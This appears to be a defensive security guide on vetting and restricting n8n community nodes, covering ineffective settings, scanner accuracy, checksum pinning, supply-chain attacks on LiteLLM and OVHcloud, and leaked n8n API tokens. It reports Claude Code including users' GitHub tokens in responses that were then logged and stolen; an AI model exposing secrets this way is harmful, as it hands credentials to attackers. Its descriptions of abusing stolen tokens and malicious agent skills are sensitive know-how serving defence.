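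There may well be newer malicious packages that nobody has recorded. Clubic's *MALFEX* reports on a separate npm campaign that the security company Checkmarx described in October 2026. Two of its malicious packages had no entry in OSV, although one had more than 37,000 downloads. For a third, OSV listed only two of the four malicious versions. The lack of an OSV record is therefore weak evidence that a community node is safe.

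### Which n8n settings restrict community nodes

n8n has several settings that appear to block this kind of access. The most misleading name is `N8N_BLOCK_ENV_ACCESS_IN_NODE`, which sounds as if it kept environment variables away from every node. n8n's *Security* gives it a much smaller scope: it blocks access from expressions and the Code node. An expression is a short formula that a user types into a node's settings, and the Code node runs code that a user writes inside a workflow.

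The setting is meant to keep the server's secrets from colleagues who build workflows, not from community nodes. A bug report on n8n's forum, *Any workflow user can exfiltrate OS environment variables via Send Email node*, showed that someone without administrator rights could email themselves the database password by putting an expression in a message. n8n has blocked this by default since version 2.0. A community node's code can still read the variables directly, without an expression.

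The file settings are harder to interpret because n8n's descriptions of them don't mention community nodes. n8n describes `N8N_BLOCK_FILE_ACCESS_TO_N8N_FILES` as blocking access to all files in the `.n8n` folder, which seems to include the master key. A second setting, `N8N_RESTRICT_FILE_ACCESS_TO`, limits file access to chosen folders. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* says this setting affects two built-in nodes that read and write files, and that it defaults to a folder called `~/.n8n-files`.

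Flaws in two of n8n's own nodes show that the restriction relies on checks in n8n's code. GitLab's *GHSA-2vx9-7wpg-88jq* (2026) reports that a built-in node for running other workflows could read workflow files from outside the permitted folders, because it skipped the checks that other file-reading nodes apply. A month later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-49465* (2026) described how the built-in Git node could copy repositories from places the setting was supposed to block. n8n fixed the first flaw in version 2.19.3. In both cases the operating system allowed the access, and only a check in n8n's code could have prevented it.

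OSV's *CVE-2025-68697* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Before version 2.0, users could call some of n8n's internal functions from the Code node in its older mode and read files on the server. The file restrictions still applied to those calls, which suggests that the internal functions enforce them. A community node that reads files through these functions is probably restricted too, but a malicious node can bypass the restrictions by using the file functions built into Node.js.

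The barcode package would have worked this way, and it read exactly the files that the first setting is meant to protect. OSV's record describes the package's code but does not report a test against an instance with the default settings. However, n8n warns that community nodes have full access to the machine, and it makes no exception for these settings.

n8n also has a guard against requests to internal addresses, including the metadata endpoint. n8n's *SSRF protection* says that it is off by default. SSRF, or server-side request forgery, means tricking a server into contacting an address of the attacker's choice. When an administrator turns the guard on, n8n checks requests from nodes whose destination a user can control, such as the HTTP Request node, according to n8n's *Enable SSRF protection*.

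Here too, the check works only if the code making the request goes through it, and a community node can deliberately avoid it. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-vhf8-cg2h-cg3p* (2026) reported that one of n8n's built-in nodes sent requests without using the check. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-77085* (2026) described the same mistake in a search tool for AI agents, which contacted addresses through an ordinary HTTP client.

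The settings compare as follows. The last column is partly inferred from these flaws, because n8n does not say how the settings apply to community nodes:

| Setting | Default in n8n 2.x | What it restricts | Does it stop a malicious community node? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `N8N_BLOCK_ENV_ACCESS_IN_NODE` | On | Expressions and the Code node | No |
| `N8N_BLOCK_FILE_ACCESS_TO_N8N_FILES` | On | File access that goes through n8n's checks | No, if the node opens files itself |
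| `N8N_RESTRICT_FILE_ACCESS_TO` | `~/.n8n-files` | File access that goes through n8n's checks | No, if the node opens files itself |
| `N8N_ENFORCE_SETTINGS_FILE_PERMISSIONS` | Off, according to the current documentation | Other accounts on the server | No, because the node runs under n8n's account |
| `N8N_SSRF_PROTECTION_ENABLED` | Off | Requests that go through n8n's guard | No, if the node makes requests itself |

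These settings are still worth using because they limit what colleagues, or an outsider with a stolen n8n login, can do. Task runners have a similar purpose. Since version 2.0, they run the Code node's contents in a separate process by default, but they do not cover community nodes. Version 3.0 turns off unverified community nodes by default, but n8n's list of changes for that version does not include isolation for the community nodes it still allows.

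To restrict a malicious community node, the owner needs a limit that the n8n process cannot bypass. For example, a firewall rule outside the n8n container can block every request from the container to the metadata endpoint, whichever package makes it.

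## Vetting an extension before installing it

n8n loads a community node with all of its own privileges, so the owner's best chance to stop a malicious one is before installation. Suppose the example company wants a fourth community node, one that books parcels with its courier. The administrator should work through these steps in order:

1. Check whether one of n8n's built-in nodes would do.
2. Look up the publisher, the source repository and the version history.
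3. Download the package from npm without installing it, and read it.
4. Run n8n's scanner on the package.
5. Install the node on a disposable machine with a worthless credential, and record its network traffic.
6. Pin the version and checksum that passed, and install only that.
7. Repeat the checks before every update.

The first step is often enough, because if the courier offers an API, n8n's built-in HTTP Request node can probably call it directly. The employee has to fill in more settings by hand, but the company avoids running a stranger's code next to its 24 credentials. A community node is seldom worth installing for a workflow that needs only one or two of a service's functions.

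### Checking the publisher

npm shows each package's maintainers, the dates of its versions and a link to its source code, usually on GitHub. The publisher types in that link, so a malicious package can point to a respected project's repository. The administrator should also look for a link in the other direction, such as a page on the courier's website that recommends the package. A new maintainer, or a sudden release after two quiet years, is a reason to read the latest version with extra care.

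Popularity is weaker evidence of safety. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, studied agent skills, which are AI agent extensions made of written instructions, often with scripts. They saw many malicious skills reach high download counts before the marketplace removed them, and warn that publishers can inflate those counts.

A repository can also change hands unnoticed. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 agent skills that depended on seven abandoned GitHub repositories, which a stranger could have taken over by registering the old account names. The two marketplaces listing these skills sent users to GitHub for the files. npm keeps its own copy of every version, which prevents this attack, but an attacker can still take over a publisher's npm account.

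### n8n's conditions for verified nodes

n8n does some of this checking itself. Developers can submit a node for verification, and the review can take up to four weeks. n8n's *Verification guidelines* set the conditions. The table shows what the main ones rule out, provided that the reviewers catch every violation:

| Condition | What it rules out | What a malicious node could still do |
|---|---|---|
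| No external dependencies | Harmful code that arrives through another developer's package | Contain the harmful code itself |
| No access to environment variables or files | Taking the master key and the database | Misuse a credential that a user attaches to it |
| One outside service per package | A node that gathers credentials for many services | Send one service's credential to a second address |
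| Not a copy of an existing node | A second Google Ads node, like the false one of January 2026 | Imitate a service that n8n does not cover |
| Same maintainer on npm and GitHub, with a public repository | Borrowing a well-known project's repository link | Act through a developer's stolen accounts |
| Publication from GitHub with a provenance statement | Uploading files from a private computer with no record of their source | Build harmful code from a public repository |

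The ban on file access would have excluded the barcode generator that read n8n's key file in July. No rule of this kind can stop a node from misusing the credential it was installed to use, because the courier node needs the courier's API key and internet access to work. A reviewer has to notice that the node is also sending the key somewhere else.

These are conditions of approval, and n8n documents no mechanism that enforces them while a node runs. A harmful version that passed the review could open the master-key file, as any unverified node could. n8n also doesn't state in the guidelines whether it reviews later versions of a node it has approved.

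n8n can refuse to verify a node for reasons unrelated to security, so an unverified node is not necessarily suspect. The node and its documentation must be in English, and *Building community nodes* states that n8n reserves the right to reject nodes that compete with its paid features.

### Reading the package that npm delivers

People who check open-source code usually read it on GitHub, but n8n installs the package from npm, and the two can differ. The `npm pack` command downloads a package as an archive without installing it. The JavaScript inside won't match the repository line by line, because developers normally write TypeScript and compile it to JavaScript. It should still be readable, and every file should have an obvious origin in the repository.

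The administrator should look for installation scripts, dependencies, any code that reads files or environment variables, and every network address. For the courier node, the only address should be the courier's. If the code downloads more code while running, the review is nearly worthless, because the publisher can change the download later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found such downloads in 2.9% of all skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, and in 21% of the skills they had confirmed as malicious.

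Attackers often scramble their code to make it hard to read, as whoever wrote the fake Google Ads node did. Some honest developers compress their code to save space, which also makes it hard to read. A node that passes parcel details to a courier needs neither, so the simplest policy is to reject unreadable code or ask the developer for a readable version.

Code can also be hidden in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen. Clubic's *OVHcloud : un pirate a glissé un logiciel espion* reports that in March 2026 an attacker used such characters to hide a loader, a small program that fetches the main malware, in four of one developer's GitHub repositories. An editor that marks these characters would reveal them, and a file size far larger than the visible text accounts for might also reveal them.

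### What a provenance statement proves

A provenance statement is a signed record that lets anyone verify which automated process built a package, and from which repository and version of the code. Since May 1, 2026, n8n has required one for every node submitted for verification, and developers have to publish through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service. The guidelines extend the rule to all community nodes, but n8n does not run npm, so it can reject only nodes submitted for verification.

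The provenance statement does not show that the code is harmless. If a repository contains malicious code, GitHub will build it and sign a genuine statement. Trail of Bits' *A peek into build provenance for Homebrew* (2024) acknowledges this but argues that the statement is still useful, because a malicious maintainer has to put the harmful code where reviewers and investigators can find it.

Somebody also has to read the record, as an attack on LiteLLM in October 2026 showed. LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives applications a single way to call AI models from many providers, and it has about 23 million downloads a week. An attack in March had already exposed data linked to nearly 2,500 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The team then tightened its release process with signed images, releases from a private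 repository and a publishing account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But in the week of the October attack, the team had temporarily widened the permissions so that two engineers could ship bug fixes every day.

The attacker had GitHub tokens from three LiteLLM engineers. One belonged to an owner of the GitHub organization, and the attacker used it to switch off a safeguard and change the release process. The process then took its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. The attacker approved the release with the second engineer's account and deleted the logs with the third's. LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0.

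Anyone who checked only for a signature would have accepted this release. But the build record for LiteLLM's container image listed the repository with the extra hyphen, so comparing that name with the expected one would have exposed the release. Comparing the package with the source code would also have worked. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* reports that the package on PyPI, the Python counterpart of npm, contained three files missing from the code on GitHub. Those files ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

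LiteLLM believes that the attacker found the tokens in the logs of the company's internal LiteLLM server, which was reachable from the internet. The company had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, include users' GitHub tokens in responses, which a LiteLLM server could then save in its logs.

### How accurate scanners are

n8n provides a scanner that anyone can run with the command `npx @n8n/scan-community-package`, followed by the package's name. It is a linter, a tool that compares code with a set of fixed rules. A pass means that the code breaks none of those rules, which is useful to know but much less than a finding that the code is safe.

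The best evidence on how well scanning works comes from agent skills, because several marketplaces scan them automatically and publish the results. Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and found that the marketplaces had flagged 46.8% of those on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

Much of that difference comes from the choice of scanner. On ClawHub's skills alone, the share flagged ranged from 16.7% to 41.9% across scanners. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

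Holzbauer and colleagues then examined skills that two scanners had both rated as risky. They used a language model to compare 2,887 cases with the GitHub project around each skill, because a skill that reads passwords, for example, may be normal in a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

This is good evidence that most alarms are false, but weaker evidence of how many malicious skills exist. The comparison left out ClawHub, whose skills have no GitHub project attached, and an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two researchers also inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious.

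Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who work for the security-scanning company Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills and found at least one critical issue in 534 of them, or 13.4%. They confirmed 76 skills as malicious by hand but did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged. The malicious share was therefore probably between 1.9% and 13.4%, not counting any the scanner missed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level checks each caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. Both results probably overstate the scanner's accuracy. The confirmed malicious skills came from those the scanner had already flagged, so the test could include few, if any, of the kind it misses, and the most popular skills are likely to be cleaner than average. The researchers warn that the figures apply only to their own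 test set.

The researchers' case for automated screening doesn't depend on those figures. They recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. People cannot read thousands of new skills in full, and skills reported after publication are removed slowly. When the study came out, 8 of the 76 malicious skills were still available.

An invented example shows what such a gate would achieve. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 packages are malicious, and that a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones but also flags 10% of the harmless ones:

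| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The reviewers read 116 packages instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 malicious ones. But a flagged package has only about a one-in-six chance of being malicious, so a flag alone justifies reading the code but not accusing the developer. If only 2 of the 1,000 packages were malicious, the scanner would raise about 100 false alarms to catch one or two.

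For a company choosing a single node, the 884 packages that passed matter more. About 1 in 440 of them is malicious, compared with 1 in 50 before the scan. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because an attacker can run a public scanner on a malicious package and rewrite it until it passes.

Attackers can also get in through the scanner. LiteLLM traced its March compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically in its build system, according to the company notice quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. The administrator should run scanners on a machine that holds no real credentials.

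### Testing with a worthless credential

The test needs a separate n8n instance with its own master key, on a virtual machine that the administrator can delete afterward. The only credential on it should belong to a trial account at the courier, with no customer data and no payment card. The administrator should start recording network traffic before installing the package, because some packages act as soon as npm installs them or n8n loads them. The recording should run outside the virtual machine, where the node can't tamper with it.

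The machine has to be disposable because some malware destroys files. Shai-Hulud 2.0, which spread through npm in November 2025, tried to delete the user's entire home folder if it found no credentials to steal or spread with, according to the workflow platform Trigger.dev.

The administrator then books a test parcel and compares every address the node contacted with the courier's documentation. Judging addresses by their appearance is unreliable. The fake Google Ads node sent its data to what looked like an n8n license server, and the malware in LiteLLM used a domain with LiteLLM's name in it.

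A clean result covers only what the node did during the test. The LiteLLM malware checked every hour for new code to run, as Tecnoandroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* describes, so its operators could have changed its behavior after a test. Other malware could wait for a certain date or for a credential that looks valuable. A malicious courier node could even put stolen data in the address field of parcels it books through the attacker's account with the courier. The traffic log would then show only the expected connections to the courier.

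### Pinning the version and checksum

The testing is useful only if the company installs exactly the files it tested. A checksum, or fingerprint, is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing one character in the file produces a completely different checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same checksum.

Since version 2.21.0, n8n has let administrators list their community nodes in the environment variable `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES`, with a version and a checksum for each. If they also set `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_MANAGED_BY_ENV` to true, n8n corrects any wrong version and uninstalls any unlisted node at every startup, so the example company has to list its 3 existing nodes along with the new one. Colleagues can then no longer add or update nodes through the settings page.

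Pinning software to exact versions has protected users in practice. In LiteLLM's March attack, customers who used the official Docker image were unaffected because it specified exact package versions. In October, the labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to a malicious LiteLLM image for about two and a half hours. Servers that pulled either label during that time received the malware, but those that pulled an older version by number did not.

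The source of the checksum matters too. On October 19, 2026, an attacker replaced the download files for five versions of the command-line tool that customers of the French hosting company OVHcloud use to control their servers. The attacker used the GitHub account of a documentation contributor who also had permission to change the tool's releases. The attacker also changed the published checksums to match the malicious files, so a customer who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. OVHcloud's installation script did not verify the checksums.

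One customer had saved the checksum of an original file in its own build system. Its builds began to fail as soon as the attacker swapped that file, and the customer reported the problem publicly. OVHcloud removed the malicious files after 94 minutes.

Sources disagree about whether the malware reached customers who installed the tool through Homebrew, a popular program for installing software on Macs. Heaton's *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (2026) cites The Hacker News as reporting that these customers were safe, because Homebrew had pinned the original file's fingerprint and would have rejected the replacement. But Help Net Security's *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* (2026) quotes researchers from OpenSourceMalware, a threat-intelligence platform, who say that Homebrew installations received the malware. The first account is more convincing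 because it explains why the installation would have failed, and the same kind of check worked for the customer who raised the alarm. Anyone who installed the tool through Homebrew that afternoon should still examine the file.

In *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise*, Bisi (2026) recommends recording the checksum of the files you examined and checking it at every installation. A checksum published beside the download mainly guards against damaged files, because someone who can replace the download can often replace the checksum too. A checksum published elsewhere is better. After the March attack, for example, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed checksums for every release the team had audited, so an attacker would have had to alter that page as well as the package on PyPI.

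The OVHcloud attack worked because GitHub lets people with the right permissions change the files in an existing release unless the project turns on a setting that forbids it. OVHcloud has since turned that setting on. Attackers also used this method against Cemu, a game-console emulator. Datadog Security Labs found malicious Linux files on Cemu's official GitHub release page, next to the original Mac and Windows files.

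npm does not let a publisher replace a version that already exists, so community nodes are less exposed to this kind of swap. A checksum still protects the company if it downloads packages through a private registry, or if someone breaks into npm itself. It covers only the package it was calculated from, however. If a node depends on other packages, those can change while the node's own checksum stays the same, which is another reason to prefer nodes without dependencies.

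### Repeating the checks at every update

A pinned node receives no security fixes, so the company will have to update it eventually, but an update can turn a harmless extension into a malicious one. Hive Pro's *Attackers Hijack Open VSX Extensions to Spread GlassWorm Malware* describes a January 2026 case in which an attacker took over a developer's account and published malicious updates to four trusted code editor extensions with more than 22,000 combined downloads. Reviewing the earlier versions would not have revealed the malicious code in the updates.

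Shai-Hulud 2.0 automated this kind of takeover. When someone installed an infected npm package, a script searched the computer for passwords and tokens. If it found an npm publishing token, it added itself to the packages that the token's owner maintained and published them as new versions. Trigger.dev puts the total at more than 500 packages and lists Zapier among the organizations hit. The infected versions came from the real accounts of established publishers, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped.

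Trigger.dev's own packages were not infected, but one of its engineers installed an infected package while trying out a new project. The attacker had access to the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours and copied the company's repositories, then spent ten minutes overwriting 199 branches of its code. The company restored the branches within seven hours but never identified the infected package. The engineer's laptop also held a deleted private key for an application that could change customers' code. Trigger.dev replaced the key and found no evidence that anyone had used it. The worm could not spread through Trigger.dev's packages because the laptop held no publishing token, and the company already required two-factor authentication for publishing.

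Trigger.dev now blocks installation scripts and refuses any package version less than three days old. The owner of an n8n instance can get the same delay by pinning only versions that have been public for at least three days. The delay would have prevented several recent infections. Trigger.dev's engineer installed the infected package about 16 hours after the malicious versions appeared. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was on PyPI for less than two hours, and several security companies spotted it within six minutes. GMO Flatt Security, which sells a service that holds new PyPI packages for three days, says none of the service's users were affected.

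Waiting works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime. Security companies watch LiteLLM closely because so many people use it, but a courier node with 40 users could stay malicious for months before anyone checked it. A delay would not have helped OVHcloud's customers, because the attacker altered versions that were weeks or months old. If an update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, waiting three days to install it may be riskier than updating immediately.

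For a routine update of the courier node, the administrator can compare the new package with the old one file by file, which usually takes far less time than the first reading. An update that introduces a new network address, dependency, installation script or maintainer needs the full procedure again. If nobody has time for that, the company would do better to remove the node and call the courier's API through the HTTP Request node.

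## Restricting or disabling extensions, and what stays exposed

If the example company replaces its 3 community nodes with the HTTP Request node, it can stop n8n from loading other people's code. n8n also has milder restrictions for companies that can't go that far. These restrictions keep a package from running, whereas the file and network settings described earlier try to limit what code can do once it is running. But they apply only to extensions, and several attacks on n8n and similar platforms in 2026 did not require an extension.

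### n8n's settings, from strictest to loosest

The administrator of a self-hosted instance sets these environment variables and restarts n8n:

| Setting | Default in n8n 2.x | What it does when used |
|---|---|---|
| `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_ENABLED` | `true` | If false, no community node installs or loads |
| `N8N_UNVERIFIED_PACKAGES_ENABLED` | `true` | If false, only verified community nodes remain |
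| `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_PREVENT_LOADING` | `false` | If true, installed community nodes do not load at startup |
| `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_MANAGED_BY_ENV` | `false` | If true, only nodes on a fixed list stay installed |
| `N8N_COMMUNITY_PACKAGES_REGISTRY` | The public npm registry | Packages come from a registry the company chooses |
| `NODES_EXCLUDE` | Execute Command and Local File Trigger | The listed nodes do not load |

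The first setting is the safest choice for a company that can do without community nodes, because it overrides the separate settings for verified and unverified ones. n8n doesn't describe it as deleting packages, so the administrator should uninstall the nodes first, or they could load again if someone reverses the setting. The fixed list can't uninstall them while community packages are off, because n8n then ignores the list and only logs a warning, according to its *Environment variable installation*.

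Disabling only unverified nodes leaves the ones n8n has reviewed, which still run with n8n's full privileges. Version 3.0 disables unverified nodes by default, and n8n warns that those already on an instance will stop loading after the upgrade. The new default can also stop n8n from starting if the company's fixed list includes an unverified node without a checksum. Administrators can avoid this by vetting the node and pinning its checksum, which n8n accepts in place of verification.

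n8n provides the third setting for emergencies in which a faulty node keeps the instance from starting, but it is just as useful when an administrator suspects a node and wants to open n8n without running that node. The setting only prevents loading at startup, so a colleague might still be able to install another package, whose installation script could run immediately.

The fixed list suits a company that wants to keep a few nodes it has examined. Each checksum must be a SHA-512 value, and n8n accepts it only if the entry also gives a version. If an entry has no version, n8n uses the version it has reviewed. If n8n has not reviewed the package, it installs whatever version npm supplies and doesn't correct it later, which largely defeats the purpose of the list. The administrator can change a version, or go back to an earlier one, by editing the variable and restarting n8n.

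A private registry is a company's own store of approved packages, and n8n requires a license to use one. Many registries can automatically fetch missing packages from npm. With that feature on, colleagues could still install almost anything. The registry's login token is also another secret in n8n's environment, so it belongs in the inventory.

n8n's *Installation and management* states that unverified community nodes are not available on n8n Cloud, and that the instance owner can turn off verified ones in the console. If an instance keeps crashing, a separate switch described in n8n's *Troubleshooting* can stop installed community nodes from loading.

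`NODES_EXCLUDE` is mainly useful for n8n's own nodes, some of which can do as much damage as a malicious extension. The Execute Command node lets anyone who can build a workflow run any command on the server. GitLab's *Execute Command Node Allows Authenticated Users to Run Arbitrary Commands on Host* (2025) treats this as an intended feature that becomes a risk when a company doesn't fully trust every user or when an attacker takes over a user's account. n8n has blocked the Execute Command and Local File Trigger nodes by default since version 2.0.

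n8n's *Block specific nodes* suggests blocking the node that reads and writes files on the server too. GitGuardian adds the SSH, Git and Code nodes, if no workflow needs them. n8n also offers node type policies, which can block a node in one project without a restart. `NODES_EXCLUDE` is stronger because n8n never loads the node at all.

Whatever the administrator enters replaces the default list of disabled nodes. n8n's example and GitGuardian's recommended configuration both list Execute Command and the file node but leave out Local File Trigger, so anyone who copies either list would turn Local File Trigger back on.

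### Checking that a setting took effect

A typing mistake in `NODES_EXCLUDE` can leave nodes unblocked. The value must be a list in JSON, a data format that requires straight double quotation marks around each name. In *Enable local file trigger node*, a thread on n8n's forum, a user reports that misplaced quotation marks in the list unblocked every node. In *The elusive Execute Command node*, another user put the name in single quotation marks and found the node still available after restarting n8n and the server.

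A third thread, *Cannot publish/activate workflow*, shows how easily people miss the mistake. A user wanted to re-enable Execute Command without unblocking other nodes, and another member suggested a value with no quotation marks around the node's name. The first user replied that it worked, but it would also have appeared to work if n8n had discarded the faulty list and unblocked both nodes.

These are individual reports, but an administrator can test the block in a few minutes by restarting n8n, opening a workflow that contains the blocked node and trying to publish it. n8n should respond with the error "Unrecognized node type". In queue mode, the main instance and every worker need the same setting.

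n8n also has a built-in audit, which an administrator can start with the command `n8n audit`. According to n8n's *Run security audits*, its report lists community nodes, custom nodes and the built-in nodes that n8n considers risky, as well as missing security settings. GitGuardian recommends running the audit regularly through n8n's public API, but also recommends turning that API off. The command avoids the conflict.

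n8n's *Specify custom nodes location* explains that at startup n8n loads any custom nodes it finds in the folder `.n8n/custom` and in any other folders administrators have added. n8n doesn't state that the community-node settings cover these folders. A malicious node that once ran on the instance could have left a copy of itself there, so the administrator should separately check that the company put every file there.

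Deleting a community node's files by hand may not remove it permanently, because n8n downloads missing packages again at startup if `N8N_REINSTALL_MISSING_PACKAGES` is on. Some Docker users need that setting because their setup loses installed packages whenever they replace the container.

### What breaks, and what a thief keeps

When a node no longer loads, every workflow that contains it can fail. A user in the forum thread *Error: Unrecognized node type: n8n-nodes-mcp.mcpClient* reports getting this error in every workflow that included a particular community node, even where the node was unconnected.

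Such failures can be hard to notice from inside n8n. *Unrecognized node type* describes how a user's webhook, an address where a workflow receives data from other services, stopped accepting submissions in January 2026. The sender received a server error, but n8n's history showed nothing. The startup log contained dozens of failed attempts to activate workflows. The cause was a built-in node that n8n had removed in version 2.0, but a blocked community node produces the same error.

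The example company should therefore search its 12 workflows for the 3 community nodes and replace them before changing the setting. n8n's migration report lists the workflows and settings that need attention before an upgrade to version 3.0. Afterward, someone should read the startup log and send a test submission to each webhook.

Turning a node off does not invalidate credentials it has already taken. The services keep accepting them until the company revokes them, so the company has to replace the credentials as well. A thief who copied the master key and the database no longer needs access to n8n. A program that the node started in the background can also keep running after n8n stops loading the node.

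### API tokens that users publish by accident

Even with every extension off, an attacker can get in with an n8n API token. These tokens let scripts and other programs manage n8n through its public API, and users sometimes publish them by mistake along with their code. In August 2026, GitGuardian reported on a search for such tokens on GitHub, covering everything it had found since April 2025. Its researchers extracted the server's address from the same commit, a saved set of code changes, and sent each server one harmless request to see whether it still accepted the token. The Hacker News published the results:

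| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Different API tokens | 4,576 |
| Server names found with them | 1,255 |
| Servers that the researchers could reach | 896 |
| Servers that accepted at least one token | 321 |

36% of the reachable servers were open to anyone who found the right commit. This is weak evidence about n8n users in general, since the researchers looked only at servers whose tokens had leaked. More than 100,000 n8n instances are visible on the internet, and 321 is about 0.3% of that. But the search covered only public GitHub commits, and tokens also leak through chat messages, logs and stolen laptops.

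Many tokens still worked because their owners had created them without an expiry date. n8n introduced a default lifetime of 30 days in February 2025, but an older token remains valid until someone deletes it. Some tokens were in environment variable files, and others were in Claude Code settings, where users had approved a command that contained both the server's address and the token.

About 30% of the 321 instances ran on n8n Cloud or a similar managed service, so paying a vendor to run the server does not prevent this kind of leak. An automatic check by the vendor can limit the damage. According to Workato's *GitHub secret scanning*, GitHub notifies Workato, another automation company, when one of its developer API tokens appears in a public repository. Workato then revokes the token and emails the customer's administrators.

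GitGuardian's own warnings had less effect. The researchers contacted four affected companies and three hosting providers, which together had about 100 of the instances. One company revoked its token at once and paid a $1,200 reward. The other three companies and one of the providers never replied.

### What an attacker can do with a token

The researchers' requests to the 321 servers showed only that the tokens worked. To find out what an attacker could do next, they set up their own fully patched n8n instance and tried four techniques with a valid token. None of the techniques needed a community node or a software flaw.

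1. They read what the API returns on request, including the list of users and the complete workflows. One workflow contained a GitHub token that they had deliberately typed into a node instead of the credential form.
2. They created a workflow that used a stored OpenAI credential, then read OpenAI's answers in the saved execution data. They could run up charges this way without ever seeing the key.
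3. They used another new workflow to read a table of names, email addresses and form responses.
4. They made n8n send the stored OpenAI key to a server they controlled, which gave them the key itself.

The first technique works only if someone has put a secret in the wrong place. The researchers found a real company whose workflow backed itself up to a public GitHub repository, including a login key that someone had typed into one of its nodes. The second and fourth techniques are harder to prevent, because a workflow platform exists to use credentials on behalf of whoever builds the workflow. For the same reason, an attacker with a stolen password for n8n's editor could do much the same.

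A token's permissions depend on who created it. Many of the leaked tokens appeared to belong to owners or administrators, probably because they set up the integrations. An attacker could also hide their activity by deleting the workflows they created. When the researchers deleted one of their own, its execution records disappeared from n8n's interface too, so an affected company would have to rely on logs kept elsewhere.

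n8n lets users restrict a credential to certain domains, which should block the fourth technique. But GitLab's *SecurityScorecard Node Leaks API Token to User-Controlled Host* (2026) describes a built-in node that sent its token to an address the user had chosen, even if the credential's restrictions did not allow it. Other built-in nodes have leaked secrets into execution data. OSV's *Custom Header Credential Values Leaked in Plaintext into LLM Node Execution Data* reports that n8n's nodes for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI providers saved some credential values there in readable form, although the editor hid them.

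n8n's *Disable the public API* recommends turning off the public API if nobody uses it, by setting `N8N_PUBLIC_API_DISABLED` to true. Attackers then can't use leaked API tokens, but scripts that manage n8n through the API also stop working. A company that needs the API can put it behind a VPN or accept requests only from known IP addresses.

n8n has separate keys for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants call outside tools. GitGuardian found 372 of these in the same commits, but only seven still worked. MCP access has its own settings, and since version 2.20.0 the variable that turns it off has no effect unless `N8N_MCP_MANAGED_BY_ENV` is also true.

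### Weak master keys and the Git node

The API never returns the master key, but GitGuardian's companion study showed two other ways to get it. The first is to guess it. n8n derived its signing secret from the master key, so anyone with one leaked token could test guesses without contacting the server. Many instances also published an ID derived from the key, which could be used to test guesses in the same way.

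The researchers found 31,793 instances through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of these, 4,398 published the ID, and 129 of those IDs matched weak master keys that the researchers already knew from GitHub. Known weak keys therefore appeared in about 3% of the instances they could check, rather than the 0.4% that the full total suggests. The rate may be lower among the rest, because instances that publish the ID tend to run older versions and their owners may be less careful in general. However, the researchers could recognize only keys that someone had already published, so they may have missed other weak keys.

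An attacker needed only a guessed key to forge logins for certain users, such as people an administrator had invited but who had not yet registered. From version 2.25.6, n8n no longer publishes the ID in the same form. Upgrading does not strengthen a weak key, so a company that has one still needs to move to a new instance.

The second way used a flaw in the built-in Git node, listed publicly as CVE-2026-25053. Anyone allowed to edit workflows could use the node to read any file that n8n could read, including the one with the master key.

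GitGuardian reproduced the attack on the key, starting from an API token that could create workflows. Given the token study, this means that accidentally committing one such token could have exposed a company's whole credential store. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.10 and 2.5.0. Excluding the Git node also closes this route, but other nodes may have similar flaws, so the company still has to install the update.

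### Flaws that attackers could use without a token

Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-21858, nicknamed Ni8mare, without a token or login. The data-security company Cyera found that n8n didn't properly check what kind of data a visitor had submitted to certain workflows with web forms. An attacker could therefore make such a workflow read a file from the server instead of an uploaded one. The flaw received the maximum severity score, 10.0. Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers* reports that attackers could use what they read to forge an administrator's session and eventually run their own code.

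Cyera's figure of 100,000 potentially exposed servers is best read as an upper limit, because an attacker also needed a suitable form that strangers could reach. n8n fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0, nine days after Cyera reported it in November 2025, and offered no official workaround. Closing the public API would not have stopped the attack, which came through the form.

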